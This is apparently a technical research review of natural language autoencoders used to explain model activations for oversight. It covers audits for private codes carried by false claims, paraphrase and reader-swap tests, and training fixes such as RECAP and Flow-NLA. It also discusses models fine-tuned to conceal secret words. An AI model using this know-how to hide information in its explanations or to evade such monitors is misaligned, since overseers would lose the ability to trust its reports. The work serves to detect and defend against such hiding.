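The swapped NLA can be both invariant to paraphrase and sensitive to content. Suppose its reconstructor has learned to treat any mention of copyright as a sign of $h_T$. It returns $h_T$ for both "The user asks about copyright rules" and "They want to know how copyright is regulated". If we change "copyright" to "trademark" in either sentence, it returns $h_C$. The reconstructor meets every requirement we have set so far, even though all the explanations are false.

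This is true of any relabelling $\sigma$ that turns paraphrases into paraphrases in both directions. If the original reconstructor is invariant to paraphrase, the relabelled one is too, because applying $\sigma^{-1}$ to a paraphrase of $\sigma(z)$ gives a paraphrase of $z$. And because $\sigma$ is one-to-one, any two texts that the original reconstructor tells apart correspond to two texts that the relabelled one tells apart. In the decomposition of a reader's output into meaning and form, the form term $e$ can stay as small as before, but $g$ now attaches the wrong output to each meaning.

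Rewording therefore can't expose a code carried by an explanation's claims. To find one, we have to know which claims are true, or use a reader that didn't learn the language from the writer. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* uses both methods.

### Flipping one claim at a time

Dingeto's *claim-flip audit* measures how much a reconstruction depends on each claim. It starts from a normalised score,

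$$\tilde r = \frac{\cos(\hat h, h) - \text{floor}}{1 - \text{floor}},$$

where $\hat h$ is the reconstruction and the floor is the average cosine between reconstructions and the wrong activations. The cosine is centred, which means that it compares the vectors after subtracting an average. A judge model then changes one claim $c$ in the explanation $z$ to a false or different alternative, giving $z_{\neg c}$, and the drop in score is

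$$\Delta\tilde r(c) = \tilde r(z) - \tilde r(z_{\neg c}).$$

A claim is grounded if the drop exceeds a threshold $\tau$. A grounded claim that is false is a candidate for a private code.

The edits have to be small for this to work. Dingeto found that the first judge model made valid edits only 68% of the time. Most of the invalid edits also rewrote text around the claim, which inflated the apparent grounding about sevenfold. The judge used for the reported results, Gemma-4-12B, made valid edits 99.3% of the time.

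On web text, the released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B scored an average of 0.84. Of 1,517 specific claims, 4.2% were grounded at a threshold of 0.02, 2.1% at 0.05 and 1.6% at 0.10. The usual figure of about 2% is for the 0.05 threshold.

These percentages are lower bounds because the score responds weakly even to information that the activation contains. In a control, Dingeto added topics to an explanation and ranked them by score, which recovered a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. Dividing 2.1% by 0.28 gives about 7.5%. This correction is rough because the two tests differ, but it suggests that low sensitivity alone wouldn't produce such low percentages if a large majority of the claims were grounded.

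Repetition could also hide a claim's effect. If two sentences both imply that the subject is trademarks, flipping one leaves the other in place, and the score may barely change. The audit would also miss a score spread thinly over many claims. If 21 claims each contributed 0.04, they would account for the whole 0.84, but none would pass the 0.05 threshold. However, they would all pass a threshold of 0.02, and only 4.2% of claims did, so thin spreading can't be the main explanation.

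Much of the missing detail seems to be absent from the activation. Linear probes recovered specific facts about 6% of the time after correcting for chance, compared with 18% for the general subject. Later layers contain somewhat more detail. For 316 false claims where the right answer was a single token, the model's output layer ranked that token in its top 50 0.6% of the time when applied to activations from the layer the NLA reads, and 10.1% of the time when applied near the end of the network. Most of this NLA's ungrounded claims are therefore probably guesses rather than a private code.

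### Rewording, shuffling and masking

Dingeto also changed whole explanations and measured how much of the score remained.

| Change to the explanation | Score | Share kept |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.84 | 100% |
| Paraphrase | 0.75 | 89% |
| Mask function words | 0.72 | 85% |
| Substitute synonyms | 0.70 | 83% |
| Shuffle the words | 0.32 | 37% |
| Mask content words | 0.04 | 4% |

Dingeto concludes that the score depends on general meaning, since a code in surface form would produce the opposite pattern. The paraphrase and synonym results are evidence against a code in surface form. The content-word result is less informative, because masking those words removes the subject, the specific claims and any code in those claims at once.

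The shuffling result is harder to reconcile with the idea that the subject is enough. Shuffling keeps every content word, so the subject should still be clear, but the score falls by nearly two thirds. Shuffling also looks much more harmful here than in Denamganaï's experiment, where it moved the reconstruction only 15% of the way to the reconstruction for another conversation. Centring probably explains part of the difference, because it subtracts the large component that activations share, which makes the remaining differences count for more. Also, one experiment used web pages and the other used chats.

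The explanations also scored far higher than the text they describe, which reached only 0.27 when Dingeto gave it directly to the reconstructor. More training could change that. Bazzani and Mossing point out that a verbalizer could satisfy the NLA objective by repeating its context word for word, since a reconstructor made from the same layers could recompute the activation. Such an explanation would contain no false claims or private code, but an overseer would learn nothing new from it.

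### Worlds where every fact is known

With web text, someone has to judge which claims are true. To avoid this, Dingeto trained small language models from scratch on stories made by filling in a template. Each story has a name, a place, an object, an activity and an ending, drawn from lists of 8 to 20 words. The NLA reads an activation after the name, place and object have appeared but before the other two, so the activation can't contain the activity or the ending. A second world, set in a marketplace, has different lists and templates.

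In one story, Mia is in a forest with a compass. The explanation scored 0.94, and flipping its claims gave these results:

| Detail | Story | Explanation | Drop when flipped | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Mia | Mia | 0.01 | true, ungrounded |
| Place | forest | market | 0.10 | false, grounded |
| Object | compass | mirror | 0.11 | false, grounded |
| Activity | juggle | paint | 0.14 | false, grounded |
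| Ending | bead | shell | 0.00 | false, ungrounded |

The reconstruction depends on three false words and hardly at all on the one true word. The clearest case is "paint". The activation was computed before the story mentioned any activity, so the word can't be a report of one and must affect the score for another reason. With eight possible activities, the choice of word can carry up to three bits of information.

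All five runs of standard training, three on the stories and two on the marketplace, produced grounded false claims. On the affected details, the share of grounded claims was 0.30 to 0.80 higher than the share of true claims.

A false word can help without being a code. The wrongly named Korean chronicle discussed earlier helped because it pointed to the right subject. If "market" helped in the same way, it should help any competent reader. To test this, Dingeto replaced the reconstructor with one that had never seen the pair's explanations. The grounded share fell from 0.53–0.89 to 0.08–0.23 on the details with codes, but true claims stayed grounded, which would not have happened if the new reconstructor were just a weaker reader in general.

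Dingeto then trained another independent reconstructor on descriptions that used different sentence frames, put the details in a different order, and shared only the words for the details. Its results stayed within about 0.05 of the first reconstructor's across three seeds. This suggests that the code is in words such as "market" and "mirror", which a faithful paraphrase has to keep in some form.

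The setup may encourage private codes. The warm start used descriptions of complete stories, so the verbalizer learned to name an activity and an ending even though it had no way to infer either. When a verbalizer must name something, training rewards any word that improves the reconstruction. Ordinary NLAs also learn from summaries that may include details missing from the activation, but their vocabulary isn't limited to a few lists, and the small models here are very different from the ones people want to oversee.

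### Rewarding claims for mattering, or for being true

An obvious remedy is to reward the verbalizer for claims that affect the reconstruction. Dingeto tried this on the released NLA in two ways, by fine-tuning on the best-scoring explanations and by reinforcement learning. Both raised the reward, which measured grounding clause by clause, but neither detectably changed the results of the separate audit of single claims. The share of claims that were grounded at the 0.05 threshold was 2.1% before training, 2.5% after fine-tuning and 2.0% after reinforcement learning.

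The verbalizer had learned to merge and repackage its sentences. Merging can help claims pass a threshold that is applied to each clause. For example, suppose two clauses make one claim each, and flipping either claim lowers the score by 0.03. Neither clause passes a threshold of 0.05, but a merged clause with a combined effect of 0.06 does, even though each claim matters exactly as much as before.

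Even a successful version would have had a flaw. The false words in a private code are already grounded, so a reward for grounding alone would favour them.

Bazzani and Mossing instead used a judge model to reward verifiably true claims and penalise verifiably false ones, for 50 steps after 500 steps of ordinary training. Claims that could be checked against the text became substantially more accurate. The one clear drawback was that the NLA became worse at reporting concepts the researchers had injected into the activation. When they used the judge throughout training, however, the explanations became vague and full of hedges, which is an easy way to avoid false claims.

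A truth reward would penalise the swapped NLA for every sentence it writes, which neither reconstruction nor a paraphrase test would do. But the judge can only reward claims it can check, and the text usually doesn't contain the information needed to check claims about what a model intends, which are the ones that matter most for oversight.

Choosing among finished explanations helps less. Dingeto sampled five explanations and had a judge pick the most truthful, but this lowered the share of false claims only from 75% to 69% because true explanations were too rare among the samples.

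### Training the model under study

The remedy that *Train the Model, Not the Reader* proposes, RECAP, changes the model whose activations the NLA reads. During that model's training, small linear predictors try to read chosen facts from its activations, and their errors enter the loss:

$$\mathcal L = \mathcal L_{\mathrm{LM}} + w\,\mathcal L_{\text{heads}}.$$

Here $\mathcal L_{\mathrm{LM}}$ is the ordinary loss for predicting text and $w$ sets the weight of the predictors. The model learns to keep the chosen facts easy to read. The correct answers come from the data, so the predictors can't succeed by sharing a private code with a verbalizer.

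In the template worlds, this worked almost perfectly. New probes could read all the chosen details, and the language-modelling loss rose by only 0.001 nats (the natural-log unit of that loss). Newly trained NLAs stated the chosen details correctly nearly every time, and no private codes appeared in five runs. For the story above, the explanation gave the right name, place and object, and changing any one of them lowered the score by about a third.

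It isn't clear why the codes disappeared. Dingeto argues that a predictor reads the activation directly, so there is no text to carry a code. That explains why the predictors have no code, but not why an NLA trained on the same activations has none, since it still communicates through text. Perhaps true words became so useful that false ones had nothing to add. In a test with one world and one seed, making only some of the details readable also prevented codes in all of them, although Dingeto had expected the codes to move to the remaining details.

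Results were weaker on Pythia-160M, a small pretrained language model. Dingeto trained it to keep the presence of 64 common content words readable. Probes then detected the words with an AUC of 0.97 to 0.99, compared with 0.77 to 0.80 without RECAP. The loss rose by 0.010 nats (about 1% in perplexity), which was not distinguishable from zero. With 512 words, it rose by 0.14 to 0.20 nats (15% to 22% in perplexity).

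The verbalizer's statements about which words occurred were true 44% of the time with RECAP and 6% without it. But 78% of the RECAP statements were grounded at the lowest threshold, so at least 34% were both grounded and false. The comparable minimum without RECAP was 42%, so RECAP reduced reliance on false wording but didn't remove it. A larger reconstructor, a direct reward for truth and several other changes didn't close the gap between what a probe could read and what the verbalizer wrote.

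This makes the probe a better check than the explanation. The probe ranked the verbalizer's true statements above its false ones with an AUC of 0.965, compared with 0.823 without RECAP. Dingeto also selected false words for how little they lowered the reconstruction score (0.022, compared with 0.173 for random false words). On these words, the probe's AUC was still 0.95, while the ordinary model's probe fell to chance.

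RECAP protects only the content that developers choose in advance, and it gave no advantage for common words outside the chosen 64. The protection must also be maintained during fine-tuning. Most of the benefit disappeared within 250 steps without the predictors, though using them at every tenth step preserved much of it. Even if a fact can be read from the model's activations, it may play no part in the model's behaviour. When Dingeto altered the activation that held the chosen content, behaviour barely changed.

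### Keeping the text and changing the reader

A paraphrase test changes the text but keeps the same reader. Keeping the text and replacing the reader can expose a code in the claims. In the two-sentence language, for example, a reconstructor that had learned ordinary English would turn every explanation from the swapped NLA into the wrong activation.

Denamganaï swapped readers between the released NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B, using the lineups of true and false accounts described earlier. The two reconstructors produce vectors of different lengths, but the swap still works because the same reader processes both the explanation and the candidate accounts, and the monitor compares the resulting vectors with each other. The table shows how many more percentage points the co-trained reader gained than the outside one.

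| Explanations from | True account | Co-trained reader's advantage | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | verbatim | –0.3 | –7.4 to 6.8 |
| Qwen | paraphrased | –5.3 | –18.3 to 8.4 |
| Gemma | verbatim | 12.2 | 4.5 to 19.9 |
| Gemma | paraphrased | –18.0 | –31.9 to –4.8 |

For Qwen, training together gave the reader no detectable advantage, and the outside reader was better at identifying which conversation an account described. For Gemma, the co-trained reader did better on verbatim accounts, which Denamganaï takes as evidence of a private convention. It did worse on paraphrased accounts because it fell below its own floor, and Denamganaï has no explanation for this. Since Gemma's advantage reverses under paraphrase, it looks more like a sensitivity to form than a stable private vocabulary.

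The Qwen result doesn't rule out a private code. The co-trained reader's advantage could be as large as 6.8 points, the top of the interval, which would be more than a third of its whole 17.8% gain on verbatim accounts. Both readers also do poorly at this task, so differences between them would be hard to detect. And if the two NLAs learned from similar warm-start summaries, swapping readers wouldn't reveal any misleading convention that both took from those summaries. The experiment does show that private codes aren't the main reason for the failures in the lineups, since both NLAs fail with either reader.

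A second swap measured reconstruction. According to Denamganaï, Audrey Anurin's *Natural language autoencoders are summarizers, but do they have to be?* (2026) found that another model's reconstructor can use a verbalizer's explanations, but loses roughly 20% to 60% of the gain from reinforcement learning. If that training had raised the FVE from 0.35 to 0.70, for example, the other model's reconstructor would reach between 0.49 and 0.63. Anurin attributes much of the reconstruction quality to sensible summaries of the preceding text, although the explanations also rely heavily on invented quotations.

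Some of what doesn't transfer may not be code. A verbalizer may learn to report details that matter for its own model's activations but are of little use for another's. Dingeto could distinguish these two causes in template worlds because the true claims were known and stayed grounded when the reader changed. Anurin's comparison, as Denamganaï describes it, doesn't divide the loss between true and false claims.

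### A paraphraser inside the training loop

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reworded explanations only to test finished NLAs. One proposal is to do it during training, by putting paraphrasers from unrelated model families between the verbalizer and the reconstructor. If $P$ is the paraphraser, the pair would minimise

$$\mathbb E\,\big\|h - \mathrm{AR}(P(z))\big\|^2.$$

This would be simple to implement. The verbalizer learns from a reward, so training doesn't require gradients through the paraphraser, and the reconstructor trains on the reworded text. Most of the extra compute would go to generating paraphrases. Bazzani and Mossing's baseline ran for 500 steps with a batch size of 256 and eight explanations in each group. If that means eight for every activation in the batch, a run of that size would need about a million paraphrases.

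No published NLA seems to have used this method, so we can only reason about its effects. If the paraphraser's output depends only on the meaning of $z$, two explanations with the same meaning get the same reward on average, and training doesn't favor either wording. A code in synonyms, punctuation or sentence structure would then no longer increase the reward. Using several paraphrasers would help further, since one might remove a stylistic habit that another preserves.

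Real paraphrasers preserve more than meaning. Many would leave the bullet points in their original order, so the order should be shuffled separately. Quotations are harder to handle, because rewording them all would destroy accurate evidence about the source text, but leaving them untouched, as Denamganaï's rewriter did, would let every invented quotation still serve as a signal.

The reconstructor could improve too. Seeing many wordings of each explanation should shrink its response to form, and perhaps also the rare large errors that rewording causes. In Denamganaï's early experiment, the response to light rewording was about thirty times the response to one false claim, so there is a lot of room for improvement.

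But the paraphraser can't remove a code that uses false claims. If "market" stands for some fact about the activation, a faithful paraphrase still places Mia at a market, and the reconstructor can still decode it. The argument about paraphrase-preserving relabellings applies here too, so whenever the plain NLA does well through a faithful paraphraser, the swapped one can as well. Blocking codes that use the form of the text might even make the writing model more likely to use false claims, since few other channels would be left, though nobody has measured this.

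Mistakes by the paraphraser would also cost some content sensitivity. Suppose trademark and copyright questions are equally common, the verbalizer always names the right one, and the paraphraser exchanges the two words with probability $p$. Under squared error, the best reconstruction from the word "trademark" is

$$(1-p)\,h_T + p\,h_C,$$

and the one from "copyright" is its mirror image. The distance between them shrinks by a factor of $1-2p$. With $p = 0.05$, the reader loses 10% of its response to the difference. Dropped details would do a different kind of harm. If a paraphraser omits a detail 20% of the time, stating that detail helps the reconstruction only in the other 80% of cases, and an NLA has little incentive to state small details to begin with.

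Training this way would also make paraphrase a weaker test. An NLA trained on reworded explanations should do well on them whether or not its claims are true, so an overseer would have to rely on claim flips and outside readers.

An experimenter could test this idea with little effort in Dingeto's template worlds by training one set of NLAs normally and another with a paraphraser in the loop. An independent reconstructor could then be used to count the false claims that only the co-trained reader depends on. If the reasoning above is right, the paraphraser should remove codes in phrasing but leave codes in words such as "market".

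## Adding noise to the reconstruction task

A paraphraser between the verbalizer and the reconstructor would add noise to the text. Adding noise to the activation instead has nearly the opposite effect, because it strengthens the training incentive for the reconstructor to use the details of an explanation. That incentive is surprisingly weak in ordinary training.

### Good reconstruction from false descriptions

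As mentioned earlier, other researchers warm-started an NLA on implausible descriptions. To produce these, Claude worked out what a model would need to predict the next word of a text, then wrote something related but false. After the warm start, this NLA's FVE was only 0.33, against 0.61 for a normally trained one. Reinforcement learning closed most of the gap but hardly corrected the claims. Denamganaï reports that the share of plausible claims rose only from 0.08% to 0.7%, while in the normally trained NLA it fell from 21% to 7.6%.

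Training does remove some kinds of text. When every warm-start description ended with a call to destroy Carthage, that sentence disappeared within 100 steps. A sentence that is the same for every activation doesn't help tell activations apart, and it uses up part of the 150-token limit. But training may keep a false claim that varies with the activation, because it can help distinguish one activation from another.

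The researchers suggest two explanations for the high FVE. One is that a few true words account for most of it. Even when told to write falsehoods, Claude almost always quoted the end of the text correctly, and the last paragraph of a typical explanation describes the final token. Deleting that paragraph ruins the reconstruction, while deleting all the others hardly affects it. An NLA whose warm start contained only final paragraphs reached an FVE of 0.67. If this explanation is right, whatever an NLA writes about the rest of the text adds only a few hundredths of FVE, and most of the score comes from a word that an overseer can already see in the transcript.

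The other possibility is that the false claims follow a pattern that the reconstructor can learn. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, by Lek, Xia and colleagues, contains a possible example. In the source text, Jonn Hart is the stage name of Di'Jonn Grizzell. The explanation correctly indicates that the text gives someone's real name, but it offers several wrong names, including "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell". These surnames look a little like "Grizzell", so a reconstructor might get useful information from them even though they would mislead a person.

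Both explanations could be partly right. In the claim-flip audit described earlier, few specific claims affected the score, which suggests that most of that NLA's false claims had little effect on it.

### Measuring content, truth and writing separately

Lek and colleagues retrained NLAs for three open models (Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-12B and Apertus-v1.5-8B) and tracked three properties of the explanations during training. The language model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash judged all three properties, but was given different material for each.

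- For *utility*, the judge answers questions from the explanation alone. It classifies the source text in twelve ways (such as topic, tense and sentiment), picks the true continuation from ten candidates, and predicts whether the model will answer, refuse or ask for clarification.
- For *source support*, it compares the explanation with the source text, splits it into claims, and labels each one supported, contradicted or unsupported. It skips claims about future text or hidden computation.
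- For *writing quality*, it reads only the explanation and counts defects such as unfinished sentences, contradictions and repetition.

High utility could come from knowing the topic alone, so Lek and colleagues added a stricter measure. They paired each source text with a similar one and wrote a question that the two answer differently. For "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book", the question could be who lent the book. The *hard-negative separation* is

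$$\log\frac{p(y \mid z_{\text{matched}})}{p(y \mid z_{\text{hard}})},$$

where $y$ is the right answer, $z_{\text{matched}}$ is the explanation of the text in question, and $z_{\text{hard}}$ is the explanation of its partner. An explanation that mentions only the lending of a book scores zero.

Separation rose from 0.6–1.1 nats after the warm start to 1.2–2.4 nats within a few hundred updates. Most of the increase came from the judge doing worse with the partner's explanation, and less from it doing better with the matched one. Lek and colleagues report these parts separately because a larger separation could reflect either better explanations or more misleading hard negatives.

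Much of this imbalance follows from how the measure works. Each text in a pair is the other's partner, and both have the same two possible answers. If an explanation makes the judge 90% confident in the right answer for its own text, only 10% is left for the partner's right answer. Since the judge starts from even odds, this is a gain of 0.59 nats on the explanation's own text and a penalty of 1.61 nats on the partner. The gain cannot exceed $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats, but the penalty has no limit, so a few very confident answers can raise the separation considerably.

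The gain alone is easier to interpret. It rose from 0.19–0.29 to 0.31–0.49 nats, which is like raising the judge's typical confidence in the right answer from 60–67% to 68–82%. The explanations came to contain more specific information. Lek and colleagues chose each partner from the same dataset by word overlap, so many pairs probably differ in more than one claim. That makes the result less surprising after Denamganaï's lineups, where DeepSeek gained little from explanations. We can't tell from either result whether a *reconstructor* would notice a single changed word, because a language model read the explanations in both cases.

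As the explanations became more informative, they also became less reliable. Lek and colleagues combined the share of unsupported or contradicted claims and the number of writing defects into an index, with each measured relative to its level after the warm start. The correlation between this index and FVE was 0.78 for Qwen, 0.96 for Gemma and 0.90 for Apertus. Any two quantities that rise steadily during a training run will correlate, so these results don't show that better reconstruction requires false claims. Lek and colleagues leave that question open.

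### Why only the average counts

Suppose that an explanation $z$ is compatible with several activations, and write $\mu$ for their average, weighted by how often the verbalizer would write $z$ for each. The released NLAs scale both the activation $H$ and the reconstruction $u$ to length 1, so

$$\|H-u\|^2 = 2 - 2\,H\cdot u.$$

Averaging over the compatible activations gives $2 - 2\,\mu\cdot u$. The best reconstruction points in the same direction as $\mu$, and its expected loss is

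$$2 - 2\|\mu\|.$$

Only the average of the compatible activations matters. If a more detailed explanation rules out some of them without changing the average, even a perfect reconstructor can't reduce its loss.

Lek and colleagues illustrate this with four equally likely activations that point right, left, up and down. The table adds two more explanations to theirs for comparison.

| What the explanation conveys | Activations left | Average | Lowest loss |
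|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | all four | (0, 0) | 2 |
| Horizontal | right, left | (0, 0) | 2 |
| Up or right | up, right | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.59 |
| Right | right | (1, 0) | 0 |

"Horizontal" and "up or right" are equally informative, since each rules out half of the possibilities. But right and left cancel out, so "horizontal" gets no more reward than an empty explanation.

Now the reconstructor also receives a noisy copy of the activation. Suppose the true activation is (1, 0), the noise has a standard deviation of 0.6 in each direction, and the noisy copy is (0.55, 0.5). Without an explanation, Bayes' rule gives "right" a probability of 51% and "up" 44%, with the rest split between the other two. The best estimate therefore lies between "right" and "up", near (0.48, 0.41), and its squared error is about 0.44. The explanation "horizontal" rules out "up", which raises the probability of "right"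 to 95%. The estimate moves to (0.91, 0) and the squared error falls to 0.008.

The noisy copy has already made "left" unlikely, so the explanation only has to rule out "up". If the copy had too much noise, it would contain almost no information and the problem of the average would return, but if it had too little, it would reveal the answer and the explanation wouldn't matter. Lek and colleagues therefore add up the errors over a wide range of noise levels. The total is about $\log 2$ nats lower with "horizontal" than with an empty explanation, which is the information gained by ruling out two of four equally likely possibilities.

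Real activations rarely cancel this exactly. An explanation that names trademarks instead of copyright will normally shift the average, so ordinary training does reward it, though perhaps only slightly. The more practical advantage of denoising may be that it gives small details more weight. In the earlier example, the difference between trademark and copyright accounted for only 0.001 of FVE. If nothing else varies in that direction, denoising makes the difference worth up to 0.69 nats, as much as any other choice between two equally likely options. In practice, other variation in that direction would partly hide the difference and reduce its value.

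### How Flow-NLA trains

Flow-NLA keeps the verbalizer's warm start and the penalty for drifting from it, but replaces the reconstructor with a denoiser. Each round of training works as follows.

1. The verbalizer writes a group of explanations for an activation.
2. The training program rescales the activation to a vector $x$ and mixes it with random noise $\epsilon$ to form $x_t = a_t x + b_t\epsilon$, where $a_t^2 + b_t^2 = 1$.
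3. The reconstructor reads an explanation, the noisy vector and the noise level, and estimates the noise. (It actually predicts $a_t\epsilon - b_t x$, from which the noise follows by simple algebra.)
4. Explanations that lead to better estimates across the noise levels earn a higher reward, and the verbalizer learns to write more like them.
5. The reconstructor trains on the new explanations too.

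With $\lambda = \log(a_t^2/b_t^2)$ as the measure of signal relative to noise, the reward is

$$R(h,z) = -\tfrac12\int_{-8}^{8}\mathbb E_\epsilon\big\|\epsilon - \hat\epsilon(x_\lambda,\lambda,z)\big\|^2\,d\lambda.$$

This is a lower bound on the log-probability that the reconstructor assigns to $h$ given $z$, up to a term that is the same for every explanation of $h$. Ordinary reconstruction also uses a log-probability as the reward, but its model can only put a single peak around its prediction. The denoiser can represent several peaks, such as one at "right" and another at "left".

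One of two simpler rewards that worked badly used a single random noise level for each example. Matched and mismatched explanations differed in score by only 0.003 at a noise setting of 0.05, compared with 0.625 at 0.95, so many comparisons were nearly useless. In the final version, about 96% of the variance used to rank competing explanations comes from the middle half of the range, where $\lambda$ lies between –4 and 4.

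The other reward had the reconstructor generate 16 possible activations from each explanation and compared them with the real one. FVE rose from 31.8% to 49.6% during training, but the generated activations became too alike. Outside the 64 main directions of variation, their variance fell from 96% to 78% of the real activations' variance. The reconstructor's average prediction was improving while it captured less of the spread, which was the problem Lek and colleagues had set out to solve. With the final reward, the variance ratio settled at 100%.

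The set of activations that fit an explanation also changes whenever the verbalizer changes how it writes explanations. Lek and colleagues therefore score explanations with a running average of the reconstructor's recent parameters, so that the reward changes gradually.

### Fewer false claims, but no finer distinctions

The table compares Flow-NLA with ordinary training, using for each run the late checkpoint that had the highest utility.

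| Model | Training | Classification accuracy | Claims unsupported or contradicted | Writing defects per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Ordinary | 79.7% | 83.7% | 1.63 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Flow-NLA | 80.3% | 71.9% | 0.99 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Ordinary | 84.2% | 77.8% | 1.38 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Flow-NLA | 83.8% | 60.8% | 0.89 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Ordinary | 77.5% | 81.3% | 1.50 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Flow-NLA | 78.4% | 72.8% | 0.75 |

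Flow-NLA lowered the share of bad claims by 9 to 17 percentage points and cut writing defects by a third to a half, while accuracy stayed about the same. Scores for predicting the model's behaviour fell by 2 points for Qwen and 4 points for Apertus, but rose by 2 points for Gemma. Most claims in the explanations are still unsupported or contradicted, so individual claims remain unreliable.

Surprisingly, Flow-NLA did not improve hard-negative separation late in training. The argument about averages suggests that it should reward finer distinctions, which this measure was designed to detect. Flow-NLA matched ordinary training for Apertus. For Qwen and Gemma, swapping explanations between partners misled the judge slightly less than it did with ordinary training, by 0.10 and 0.16 nats. On these models, the blind spot doesn't seem to be what keeps explanations from being more specific.

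It is then unclear why the false claims decreased. Lek and colleagues acknowledge that nothing in the new reward favours true claims. The verbalizer may simply have moved less from its warm start, since Flow-NLA's share of bad claims stayed near or below its starting level while that of ordinary training rose by up to 11 points. Averaging the reconstructor's parameters could also have helped. Comparing Flow-NLA with ordinary training that uses the same averaging, at equal distance from the warm start, would help separate these causes from the effect of noise. Lek and colleagues caution that differences in providers and inference also limit what can be attributed to the new objective.

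Each run used eight NVIDIA GH200 GPUs. Flow-NLA's reward also requires denoising at several noise levels for every explanation, whereas ordinary training needs only one reconstruction.

### Noise in the activation and noise in the text

Flow-NLA adds noise to the activation and leaves the text intact. The reconstructor receives the noisy activation and has to use the text to choose between the originals that could have produced it, so it is less accurate if it ignores a word that distinguishes them. Adding noise to the text trains the reconstructor to ignore whatever the noise changes, because it has to recover the same activation from altered versions of an explanation. SimCSE's encoder learns to ignore dropout in much the same way.

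Some kinds of noise reduce the reconstructor's sensitivity to content more than others. Suppose that training replaces the word "trademark" with a blank in a fifth of the explanations that contain it. The reconstructor can detect the blank, so it can use an average for those cases and still rely on the word whenever it appears. If training instead replaces the word with a random one, the reconstructor becomes less sensitive to the difference between trademark and copyright, as it would with a paraphraser that sometimes exchanged the two words.

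Blanks would probably also reward the verbalizer for repeating details. If training hides each word a fifth of the time, a detail that appears once reaches the reconstructor 80% of the time, while one that appears twice reaches it 96% of the time. Repetition makes the writing worse and can keep a claim-flip audit from detecting a claim's effect.

### Truth rewards and longer training

Flow-NLA reduces false claims indirectly, whereas Bazzani and Mossing reduced them directly with the brief truth reward described earlier and also changed the verbalizer's input. Their baseline reads one activation from layer 24 of Qwen3-8B. The improved version reads activations from 28 layers, plus a learned weighted average of activations from earlier in the text, but still reconstructs only the layer-24 activation.

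The wider inputs mainly helped the NLA find information. Reading many layers made it more sensitive to concepts the researchers had injected at an early layer, and to the secret words of some models trained to conceal one. The average over earlier positions helped it identify when a book was written. The clear reduction in false claims came from the truth reward. In the training phase that used this reward, a judge compared each explanation with the text so far and with four sampled continuations, and scored it from 1 to 9. This score accounted for about half of the variance in the reward.

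The judge was instructed to give almost no credit to true but vague statements, and the short phase raised a separate vagueness score only from 3.2 to 3.6. An earlier attempt to penalise false claims throughout training had increased vagueness much more. For example, one source text announces a Korean-language event with Cornell gift cards as prizes. The baseline NLA placed the event at UC Berkeley and Loyola Chicago, while the NLA with supervision throughout training described an academic event in a "likely university setting". The second explanation is more accurate, but it wouldn't help a reader identify which university the model was representing.

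Bazzani and Mossing also tried averaging activations over a window of text, so that one explanation could cover many tokens. Wider windows made secret words harder to recover, because those words show up mostly at the start of the assistant's turn. But wider windows made fabricated facts easier to detect, until the window grew longer than the fabrication. Averaging removes whatever is specific to one position, so whether it helps depends on how long the relevant content lasts.

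To see what longer training does, they averaged results over four NLA recipes with three runs each. Every evaluation improved sharply in the first 100 steps, and then they diverged:

| Evaluation | After step 100 |
|---|---|
| Naming a model's secret word | mostly kept improving |
| Reporting an injected concept | mostly kept improving |
| Telling whether a hint changed an answer | no improvement |
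| Estimating a blog author's age | no improvement |
| Naming a plausible method for a maths answer | declined |
| Dating a book's historical period | declined |

The declines came while the reconstruction reward was still rising. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that content which contributes little to reconstruction is replaced by content that contributes more. That would fit the results on the final paragraph, since an explanation has limited space and the last few words of a text are very useful for rebuilding an activation. When they gave another version of the NLA twelve consecutive activations, its explanations copied an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens from the source, compared with 2.8 for the baseline. A reconstructor that read only the last twelve tokens of the source instead of an explanation reached an FVE of 0.64, compared with about 0.8 for this NLA.

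Stopping training earlier may therefore be an easy way to keep useful content. In the runs by Lek and colleagues, the hard-negative separation also levelled off after about 200 updates. But stopping early would weaken performance on tasks that keep improving, such as finding secret words, so the right stopping point depends on what the auditor is looking for.

### Training for the distinction itself

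No published experiment seems to have retrained a reconstructor with perturbed text, a paraphrase penalty or a contrastive loss over true and false accounts. The closest is in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* by Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), who used models that had each been fine-tuned to conceal a secret word. They subtracted the original model's activation from the fine-tuned model's and gave the verbalizer the difference. They added a bonus to the usual reconstruction reward when the verbalizer's text contained the secret word.

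The training set had six secret words, along with word analogies such as "king" minus "man" plus "woman". On seven new secret words, the share of explanations that named the right one rose from 9.2% to 35.8% for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 5.9% to 10.0% for Gemma-3-12B. Qwen's explanations seldom named another model's secret word, so the verbalizer hadn't just learned to list likely nouns. But they also mentioned hints and secrets 9 percentage points less often, averaged across token positions. Rewarding one kind of content seems to have displaced another, as in the longer runs by Bazzani and Mossing.

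Blasi Núñez and colleagues also tried a penalty similar to a contrastive term, subtracting 0.5 from the reward for each wrong secret word from the training set that appeared in an explanation. It didn't improve the results, perhaps because the verbalizer rarely wrote those words. The training method compares explanations of the same activation, so a penalty that applies to none of them has no effect.

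Denamganaï proposes two experiments on the reconstructor. The less demanding one leaves the reconstructor unchanged and trains a small model to score accounts from its output, in place of the cosine. If the small model can tell true accounts from rivals, the reconstructor's output already contains the distinction and the cosine loses it. If it can't, the second experiment adds a contrastive loss over true accounts and rivals to NLA training.

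That loss would need careful data, because a reconstructor might learn to recognise rivals by the traces that editing leaves. Pairs like those of Lek and colleagues would avoid this. Take an activation $h_T$ from a conversation about trademarks and $h_C$ from a similar one about copyright, with accurate descriptions $c_T$ and $c_C$. Writing $s(c,h)$ for the cosine between $\mathrm{AR}(c)$ and $h$, the loss could be

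$$\max\big(0,\gamma - s(c_T,h_T) + s(c_C,h_T)\big) + \max\big(0,\gamma - s(c_C,h_C) + s(c_T,h_C)\big).$$

Each description is true in one half and false in the other, so a preference for its style can't reduce both terms. Randomly rewording both descriptions would also train for paraphrase invariance.

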